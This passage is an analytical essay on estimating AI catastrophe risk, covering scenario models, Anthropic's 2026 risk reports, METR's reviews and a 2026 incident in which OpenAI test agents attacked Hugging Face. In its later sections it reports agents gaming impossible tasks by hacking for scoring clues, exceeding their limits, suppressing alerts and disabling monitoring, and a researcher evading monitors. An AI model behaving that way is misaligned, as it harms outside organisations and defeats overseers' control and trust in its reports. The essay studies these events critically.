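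The usual reply is that a government has to act on some view of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose that delaying a new AI model would cost society $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If that chance is *p*, the delay is worth its cost when

½ × *p* × $1 trillion > $10 billion, so *p* > 2 per cent.

A government that accepts the other figures and still refuses the delay is acting as if the risk were below 2 per cent. It may have other reasons, such as doubting that a delay would help or thinking that it has no right to impose one. The calculation only requires the government to decide whether the risk is above or below 2 per cent.

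The reactor and Shuttle disputes support this reply, since people who had no calculated probability still spoke of a one-in-a-million core melt or a chance of success very close to 1. Altman did something similar when he refused to give a number and called the odds "very low". Informal estimates like these are harder to correct than published ones because nobody can see how people reached them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about p(doom). When two groups of well-informed people can differ by a factor of more than 160, a government has no good reason to base a law on 25 per cent instead of 5. Their argument is weaker for narrower risks, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, where researchers can find some evidence about each step. Companies and regulators will have to estimate some of those risks anyway. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies already calls for risk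 modelling by "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

### From a scenario to a probability

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available methods and took particular inspiration from the Rasmussen study. Like Rasmussen's event trees, the models divide a disaster into steps. Modellers choose a scenario, list the steps needed for it to succeed, and estimate each step twice, first without AI and then with it.

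All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals want to shut down a country's card payments for at least a week and demand a ransom.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt gets into the network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of then reaching the central systems | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that operators then fail to restore service within a week | 5% | 5% |
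| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Multiplying down each column gives one successful attack per century without AI and six with it, so the model's estimate of AI's contribution is five attacks per century.

The first column is the baseline, which modellers can estimate partly from records of past attacks. The second is harder to estimate because it describes something that may not have happened yet. Modellers look for a test that resembles the step, such as a set of hacking exercises, and see how well an AI system scores. Experts then judge how much a system with that score would improve a real attacker's chances. Each expert gives a range, and the modellers carry the ranges through the calculation using the Monte Carlo method, as Rasmussen's team did.

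*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, built for SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes better risk management by AI companies. Each model covers a different kind of cyberattack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts converted scores on two sets of hacking tests into estimates for the separate steps. The team also had AI language models play the part of experts. This is inexpensive, but language models are trained on what human experts have published, so their agreement with those experts adds little evidence.

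Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on the others. Modellers can update such a network with information from new test results or real attacks. But a large network requires many probabilities, and experts have trouble giving reliable ones.

The reviewers also have a stake in the methods they review. Malcolm Murray helped build SaferAI's cyber models, and Anna Katariina Wisakanto developed another method, which she and her co-authors call "robust and defensible". But most of the review is about unsolved problems, so it does not seem intended to promote their work.

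### Asking insurance underwriters

All these models depend on someone thinking of the right scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of them. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI disasters. Insurance underwriters, who set the price of covering a risk, would then estimate how likely each story was and how much it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would start again with new stories.

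The underwriters' basic calculation multiplies how often an event happens by its average cost. If a successful attack on the payment system cost $20 billion, the example above would give

0.06 per year × $20 billion = $1.2 billion per year.

An insurer would have to charge at least that much to avoid losing money in the long run.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is. They also expect that spelling out every step would expose some frightening stories as implausible. This could help, but added detail often makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written. The AI Impacts survey found something similar when its question mentioned a cause. To avoid this, underwriters would have to estimate the probability of a whole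 class of similar events instead of one story.

The proposal draws on an American terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off, so the exercise is a precedent for estimating the damage but not the probability, which is harder to estimate.

Underwriters have a stronger incentive than most experts to estimate risk accurately, since an insurer that sets its price too low may lose money. But an underwriter who prices an imaginary policy loses nothing by being wrong, and Carpenter and colleagues say that creating insurance is not the aim in itself. There might be no real policy to sell for the largest disasters, because private insurers might refuse to cover them in full, as they did with reactors in the 1950s.

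### How the models compare with the reactor studies

Rasmussen's team had poor data for many parts of a reactor but could look up how often similar valves and pumps had failed elsewhere. AI risk modellers have reasonable records of ordinary cybercrime but almost none of attacks that used AI from beginning to end. An AI system that solves a hacking exercise may still fail against a real company whose staff are watching for intruders, or it may do better with a skilled criminal's help. The AI figures also go out of date faster than a valve's failure rate, which stays useful for years, because AI companies replace their models every few months.

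AI modellers can make the mistake that reactor analysts made, treating failures with a shared cause as independent. Suppose a company's filter fails to block 1 in 10 requests for help with each of two steps in an attack. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker gets help with both steps, but a trick that gets past the filter once will probably work again. If it always does, the chance is 1 in 10. Bayesian networks can represent this connection, but only if someone has noticed it.

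Modellers may also leave out an important kind of accident. The reactor studies missed the operator errors at Three Mile Island and included fires only after the one at Browns Ferry. Jackson and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the fields when they say that engineers can clearly specify how nuclear and aerospace systems fail but cannot do so for AI. The problem is still worse for AI, because people use it for so many purposes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that most organizations do not systematically list possible misuses.

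An incident like the Browns Ferry fire has already happened with AI. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, ABC7 reports. Nobody had told the models to attack those organizations. A risk model of criminals misusing AI leaves out such incidents, however careful its estimates of each step, because the attacker is the AI system itself.

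The models make uncertainty more visible than a p(doom) does, but the range can still be too narrow. Suppose each of the four figures in the "with AI" column could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the final figure is uncertain by a factor of about 4, which gives a range from one successful attack every 67 years to one every 4 years. If the same experts supplied all four figures and were too optimistic or too pessimistic throughout, the factor is 2⁴, or 16, and the range runs from one attack every 270 years to about one a year. Monte Carlo calculations often assume independent errors, but experts from the same small field who study the same tests may well make the same mistakes.

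Outsiders can examine some of this work. Saeri and colleagues put all their data online, and critics can dispute the written steps of a scenario model one at a time. But a complete model of a biological or cyber attack might help someone carry it out, so modelers have good reason to withhold the most important details. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Whoever decides which reviewers get full access then has great influence over the review, as Levine did when he helped choose the Lewis Committee.

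For now, the models deserve about as much trust as the NRC gave the Rasmussen study in 1979, when it let staff use the study to compare risks but not rely on its overall probability. In the payments example, halving the chance that operators fail to restore service in time would halve the expected number of successful attacks, even if every other figure in the table is wrong. A bank or government that didn't know whether to expect six or sixty attacks a century could still act on that.

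## Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and METR's review of it

AI companies usually rate the danger from their own products in words, while researchers who model AI risk estimate it as a number, such as six successful attacks a century. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on four kinds of catastrophe that its models might cause, and rated each risk "low" or "very low". METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed the part about AI that automates scientific research. It agreed that this risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown it.

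### A report on the whole company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling models as they become more dangerous. Anthropic tested the format in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage by its models, and it expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

With each new model, Anthropic also publishes a system card, which mostly describes what that model can do. A risk report covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and the safeguards around them, such as monitoring and protection against theft. These were the grades in February:

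| Risk | Grade |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organization that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development in important fields | Very low |
| People use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| People use AI to make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic did not attach numbers to these grades, so "very low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. It concluded from the grades that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The company had an interest in low grades, since a high one would have been an argument for stopping that work.

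### From a junior researcher to a catastrophe

Anthropic described three ways automated research could lead to disaster. One country might gain a large enough lead in technology to dominate the others. AI models with dangerous goals might use new inventions to take control from humans. Or AI might speed up AI research itself so much that many other dangers arrived at once. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely any of this was, but the company called it at least plausible once AI could do nearly everything human researchers do.

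The argument that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, did not pose this danger has five steps:

1. A catastrophe of this kind requires AI that can do nearly all the research in an important field.
2. Anthropic understands AI research best, so it uses that field as an early indicator for the others.
3. A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic cannot do nearly all AI research.
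4. Opus 4.6 could not replace one, even after three months of improvements to the software tools around it.
5. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is therefore very low.

The third step is the strongest. Replacing a beginner is much easier than replacing a whole research staff, so the argument has some margin for error.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises objections to the first two steps. METR thought AI research was probably an early indicator, but Anthropic had not argued for this. Anthropic could, for example, have compared its models with human experts in several fields.

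METR's objection to the first step, that AI could greatly speed up research without doing all of it, is more serious. Suppose researchers spend 10 per cent of their time choosing what to study, and AI does the other 90 per cent of the work almost instantly. Research would go ten times faster, even though the AI could not replace any researchers. The real gain would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power, but it could still be large enough to be dangerous. In the same report, Anthropic recommended that the whole industry take precautions with models that could "dramatically accelerate" research, but its own argument considered only models that could fully automate it.

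The report's risk grade also fell within a few pages. After discussing what Opus 4.6 could do, Anthropic wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". It later graded the overall risk "very low", citing only the same limits. METR was uncertain whether the limits justified even "low".

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic would have preferred to rely on tests, but Opus 4.6 was too good at them. On one internal set of AI research tasks, the model reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on another set would rule out a model as the equal of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test leaves out much of a researcher's job, so a score above 0.6 does not show that a model can do that job, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule it out.

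Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving. It thought the pace had been fairly steady for about a year but had little confidence in this estimate, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Staff said the model could not manage a vaguely defined, week-long task and lacked the knowledge of the organization needed to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them between 30 and 700 per cent more productive, with a median of 100 per cent. These estimates lend some support to METR's point about acceleration, although doubling one person's output does not double the pace of a whole field.

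METR, which saw the questions, found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had disclosed this, but the summary in the risk report left it out. After contacting the five again, Anthropic explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

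One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted them among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some after a second conversation, and that one had not answered.

### What 16 answers can show about a small probability

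All 15 would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 in 10,000. Asking more people would not have narrowed the range of 0 to 50 per cent, even if 1,500 had ticked that box.

A larger sample would give a better estimate of how many of Anthropic's staff thought the model could replace a junior colleague, but that share is not the probability that they were right. If the 15 were a random sample, zero yes answers would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a share of up to about 18 per cent. The first round, with 5 yes answers out of 16, gives a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 59 per cent.

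The gap matters more when the answers are used to support a claim about catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace a junior researcher would have a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. If there is a 49 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 is such a model, the overall risk is about 2.5 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance, the overall risk is 0.05 per cent. The survey answers are consistent with both figures, and few people would call a 2.5 per cent risk "very low".

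The second conversations could also have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose three of the 16 really thought the model could do the job, but two of them misread the question and answered no. Suppose two of the other 13 also misread it and answered yes. The first count would still be three, because the errors cancel. If Anthropic then rechecked only the yes answers, it would correct two of the four mistakes and the count would fall to one.

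METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It rated this as a minor problem, and the survey's wording as another. Employees were told in the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model needed the company's next level of safety measures, and the table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

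METR also doubted that employees could judge such things well, partly because of its own research. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated the model, and the true risk would be lower than their answers implied. But the survey also asked what the model could do with better tools that nobody had built yet, and people who had not used it for long could easily have underrated that.

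METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, more neutral wording and other kinds of evidence, such as how efficiently AI developers use computing power over time. With finer answers, Anthropic could have reported that its staff thought the chance was very small, but the accuracy of that estimate would still depend on how well they could judge it.

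The survey does support the claim that Opus 4.6 probably could not yet replace a junior researcher. If it obviously could have, some of the people working with it every day would probably have noticed and stuck to their answers. But that claim is much weaker than the claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low.

### METR's verdict and where it came from

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic then privately gave METR more information, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made. METR found this useful but still not enough.

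METR accepted the "very low" grade because of evidence from outside Anthropic. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, including on long software tasks. The public had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated much of any dangerous research field.

Months of public use are reasonable evidence that a model cannot do something, especially when many people would like it to. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it wrote its February report, and no company can have it when deciding whether to release a model. METR's agreement therefore shows that the grade was probably right, but not that Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. A weak argument that happened to give the right answer about Opus 4.6 could give the wrong one about a more capable model.

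METR also commits itself to fairly little by agreeing with a grade that has no number attached. The Lewis Committee, by contrast, had a published figure and error bands to criticize.

### The terms of the review

METR began the review on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with more detail on its evidence, including the survey questions, and the two organizations discussed it in a shared chat channel. Because they had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR was free to tell readers about any removals, but Anthropic made none.

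Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing the review. METR accepted this because the process was still experimental, and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, since a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid being blocked. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was working on a review, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

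METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements in March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR assessed the report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the report to say that one employee had not directly answered the main question, and would add the word "modest" to the description of the improved tools.

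Sharing drafts lets a company correct mistakes, which Rasmussen's team often failed to do when reviewers pointed them out. But sharing drafts can also make a report look better than it was. METR avoided this by publishing both versions and recommending that people read the original, which lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem.

### The earlier review of the sabotage report

A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another Anthropic document, on the danger that Opus 4.6 would act against the people using it. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It considered eight ways sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code or copying itself to computers outside the company.

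METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, agrees with the grade. METR fully accepted Anthropic's conclusions about five of the eight dangers and mostly accepted the other three. It had two main objections. The first was that a model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, which would make tests of its behaviour less reliable. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

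METR saw an unredacted version of the report, including five passages that Anthropic kept from the public, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that publishing the five passages would have hurt Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm.

In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had problems with its method and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about hidden tasks but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

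METR again relied partly on public use, saying it was more confident because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its later review was harsher, as METR would probably have rejected the conclusion without outside evidence. In both reviews, though, METR gave the same grade as the company.

### Higher grades in August

By August 2026 Anthropic had much more capable models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here roughly means a model working towards something unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow.

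In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still" supported a grade of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's own reasoning ruled out "very low". The company had graded one part of the total risk, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

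Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a more formal argument than the February one. For misalignment that nobody has caused on purpose, Anthropic multiplied three things: how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. An outside reader laid out the grades in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, an online post:

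| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in many situations | Very low | No grade given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to certain situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with likelihood) | Low |

This resembles a path through one of Rasmussen's event trees, but with words in place of probabilities. A reader cannot multiply "very low" by "somewhat low", and so cannot check whether the overall estimate follows. The missing grade is for what would happen if a model were misaligned in many situations without anyone knowing, which is probably the most dangerous case.

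Several of the grades also depend on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to hide bad behaviour from Anthropic's monitoring. If they can hide it, the company may be wrong both about how often its models are misaligned and about how much harm it would prevent. This is the AI equivalent of a common-cause failure. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the models cannot evade monitoring and 1 in 40 if they can. With a 5 per cent chance that they can, the total is

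(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.025) ≈ 0.0013,

which is 13 times the first figure. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Anthropic had also recently missed behaviour that no model was trying to hide. According to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during testing, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when it searched old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. How long a company took to notice past failures is important evidence when it argues that it would have seen warning signs.

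### The staff survey's successors

The grade for automated research rose from "very low" to "low" in August. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was "less confident" than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

Anthropic would have had difficulty repeating its February argument. Mowshowitz reports that substantial numbers of its engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. The company argued instead that its models could not replace its entire research staff, a much harder task. Whether they can do that is closer to the real danger than whether they can replace junior researchers, but relying on it gives up most of the safety margin in the earlier argument.

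Anthropic also had new evidence from CoBench, a test that measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. The company thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85 per cent.

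CoBench is better evidence than a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50 per cent", because it can show how close a model is getting. But the 85 per cent figure is Anthropic's own judgement, much like the 0.6 that Opus 4.6 had passed in February. Anthropic also changed the threshold in its policy to AI doubling the pace of AI progress, which deals with METR's complaint about partial automation. Anthropic thought AI had sped up progress but not yet doubled its pace.

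Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. For much the same reason, Kent had asked physicists to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment. Revising a definition can improve it, but revisions between reports make it harder to tell whether the risk has changed or only the way of measuring it.

### Biological weapons and a missing safeguard

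The August report also cast doubt on an earlier grade. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. These filters are supposed to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. About 50,000 people had access and had some 133 million exchanges with the models.

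Anthropic listed the filters in its February risk report, in the middle of this period, among the protections supporting its "very low but not negligible" grade for known weapons. Anthropic had not discovered the gap, and an outsider could not have found it by reading the report carefully. According to Mowshowitz, the August report retroactively raised February's risk from "very low" to "low".

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published by outsiders after Anthropic released that later model, urges the company to gather better evidence on this subject by commissioning independent risk assessments, developing new tests with outside groups and making more use of human testers. The reviewers knew of no new automated test since May 2026 for whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert weapons researchers.

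### Who reviewed the August report

Anthropic's rules allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment argument and published the result. Claude found some real weaknesses, including that the company's training may have made its own tests less reliable. But this review can't replace an outside one, because Anthropic trained Claude and Claude was assessing models much like itself.

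METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. As before, Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology.

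Outside review had therefore become more limited as the risk grew. In March METR had received answers to more than two dozen questions about a model that the public was already using. In October it had only the report, which covered Model 2, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release. METR therefore could not rely on months of uneventful public use as evidence, as it had twice before. Anthropic had by then announced fuller access for independent evaluators, but METR had agreed to this review before the announcement.

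Anthropic published the higher grades about three months before it sold shares to the public. The sale, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from a group that had just organized a public statement criticizing the company. The timing is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a firm trying only to please investors would be unlikely to volunteer that its products had become more dangerous. But companies selling shares also have a legal reason to disclose risks, and a grade of "low" is still reassuring. The reported increase in risk is therefore more believable than the "low" grade.

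### What the other companies publish

OpenAI publishes system cards for its major models. Under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's scaling policy, it judges whether a model has reached a "high" or "critical" level of ability in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

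Google DeepMind's similar Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company has published reports on whether its leading models reach them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, first published in 2025, starts from particular catastrophes and describes when the company would hold back a model or stop developing it.

These documents mostly cover what one model can do and which safeguards it needs. They can show that a model is below a threshold without giving the company's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic publishes risk reports in addition to its system cards, and the risk reports include models that the public cannot use.

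Outsiders have examined the other companies too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and all four companies took part in METR's pilot assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Because Anthropic publishes more, people can find more to criticize. Suppose one company has 20 serious safety failures and discloses ten, while another has 40 and discloses one. The first would look ten times worse, even though it has half as many failures. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected failures about this bad but had not expected the company to reveal them, though he said his view would change if Anthropic was withholding worse ones.

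Likewise, METR found the unanswered question and the 50 per cent box in the staff survey because Anthropic had shown it the survey and explained what happened to the five employees. METR would have had nothing to correct if Anthropic had published only the word "low".

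## Who else checks AI companies' risk estimates

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR checked the company's arguments about itself. In May 2026 METR published its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, an early test of METR's judgement and OpenAI's. Governments also test AI models, and some have passed laws on what companies must disclose about the risks.

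### Four companies in one report

METR asked whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, could have started a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Each also gave METR private information about how its staff used and monitored AI.

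METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. All four companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but none could veto it, whereas Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had already stated the goal of regularly assessing whole companies instead of single models. Company-wide assessment suits the danger in question because staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does. METR tentatively plans a second round for late 2026.

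The companies still had considerable control over what METR published. They could redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

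A company could also leave the pilot, without METR telling anyone, until it had approved its private information for publication. Such a rule could skew an industry-wide result. Suppose eight companies start and METR finds serious problems at four of them. If three of those four leave, the public report covers five companies and describes problems at one. The reported share with problems is then 20 per cent instead of 50, even though the report contains no false statements.

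Outsiders can't tell whether any company left. By November 2026, METR's website listed Amazon among the companies helping to pilot its risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the May report. It probably joined later, but under these terms outsiders can't rule out that it joined earlier and left before the report.

METR relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. If it writes a harsh report, it may lose that access, as a paid consultant may lose a client, and it would then have much less to assess. A reader of the report's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR's donors may give it an incentive to be harsh, since people who give money to study AI risk presumably think the risk is serious.

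### What METR concluded

METR gave no probability. It concluded that agents in February and March "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, says more precisely that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

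That is more useful than a grade of "very low", because a reader can imagine an event that would prove it wrong. The first half is harder to test, because "plausibly" is as vague as Amodei's "might". Even if no one ever found a rogue deployment, that would not prove METR's statement wrong.

METR drew on six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and reports of past misbehaviour. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

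### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them contacted one another, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets.

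OpenAI's earlier assessments are hard to test against this attack because its Preparedness Framework rates what a model can do without giving a probability that the model will do it during a test. OpenAI also publishes system cards for major models, but the main model in the attack was an internal one. OpenAI told METR that by August even its own researchers could not use that model.

Outside testing before release did not prevent the attack either. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, on 26 June. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems that same day. The hacking test began 11 days later.

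METR's May report was more accurate about the agents' motives. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. The July agents fit this description. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scoring worked, though they recognized that this was outside their task.

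Rasmussen's team had similarly anticipated the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island without predicting its path. But METR's success is little evidence of whether it could have estimated the probability of such an attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and it had evidently surprised even someone who studies such dangers for a living.

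By the autumn, METR's more reassuring judgement about monitoring rested on out-of-date evidence. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The monitors were different from the ones METR had considered and the models were probably newer, so METR may have been right about the spring.

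### Whether OpenAI changed its estimate

OpenAI published its own account of the attack on 26 August, the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to Xinhua, OpenAI announced better isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It has also created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. These changes to safeguards don't show how likely OpenAI thought such an attack was in June, or how likely it thinks another one is now.

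Anthropic, by contrast, raised a published grade after incidents of this kind, so readers can at least see which way its assessment moved.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to toughen an AI safety law it had opposed. The company may have learned from the attack, or it may have thought rules that bind its competitors were better for it than a scandal that mainly concerned itself, or both.

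California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

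The state has an interest in making the gap look large, and the two counts may define losing control differently. If the counts are comparable, an estimate of the incident rate based on OpenAI's public statements would have been too low by a factor of about three. When researchers can estimate a risk by counting incidents instead of modeling it, a company can therefore bias the estimate through its public statements, without doing any calculation itself.

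### The terms of the investigation

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the extra time changed their understanding. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was usually the name of an agent.

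OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack they were analysing, for some of this work.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and general terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 of them word for word, and METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it had pointed out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

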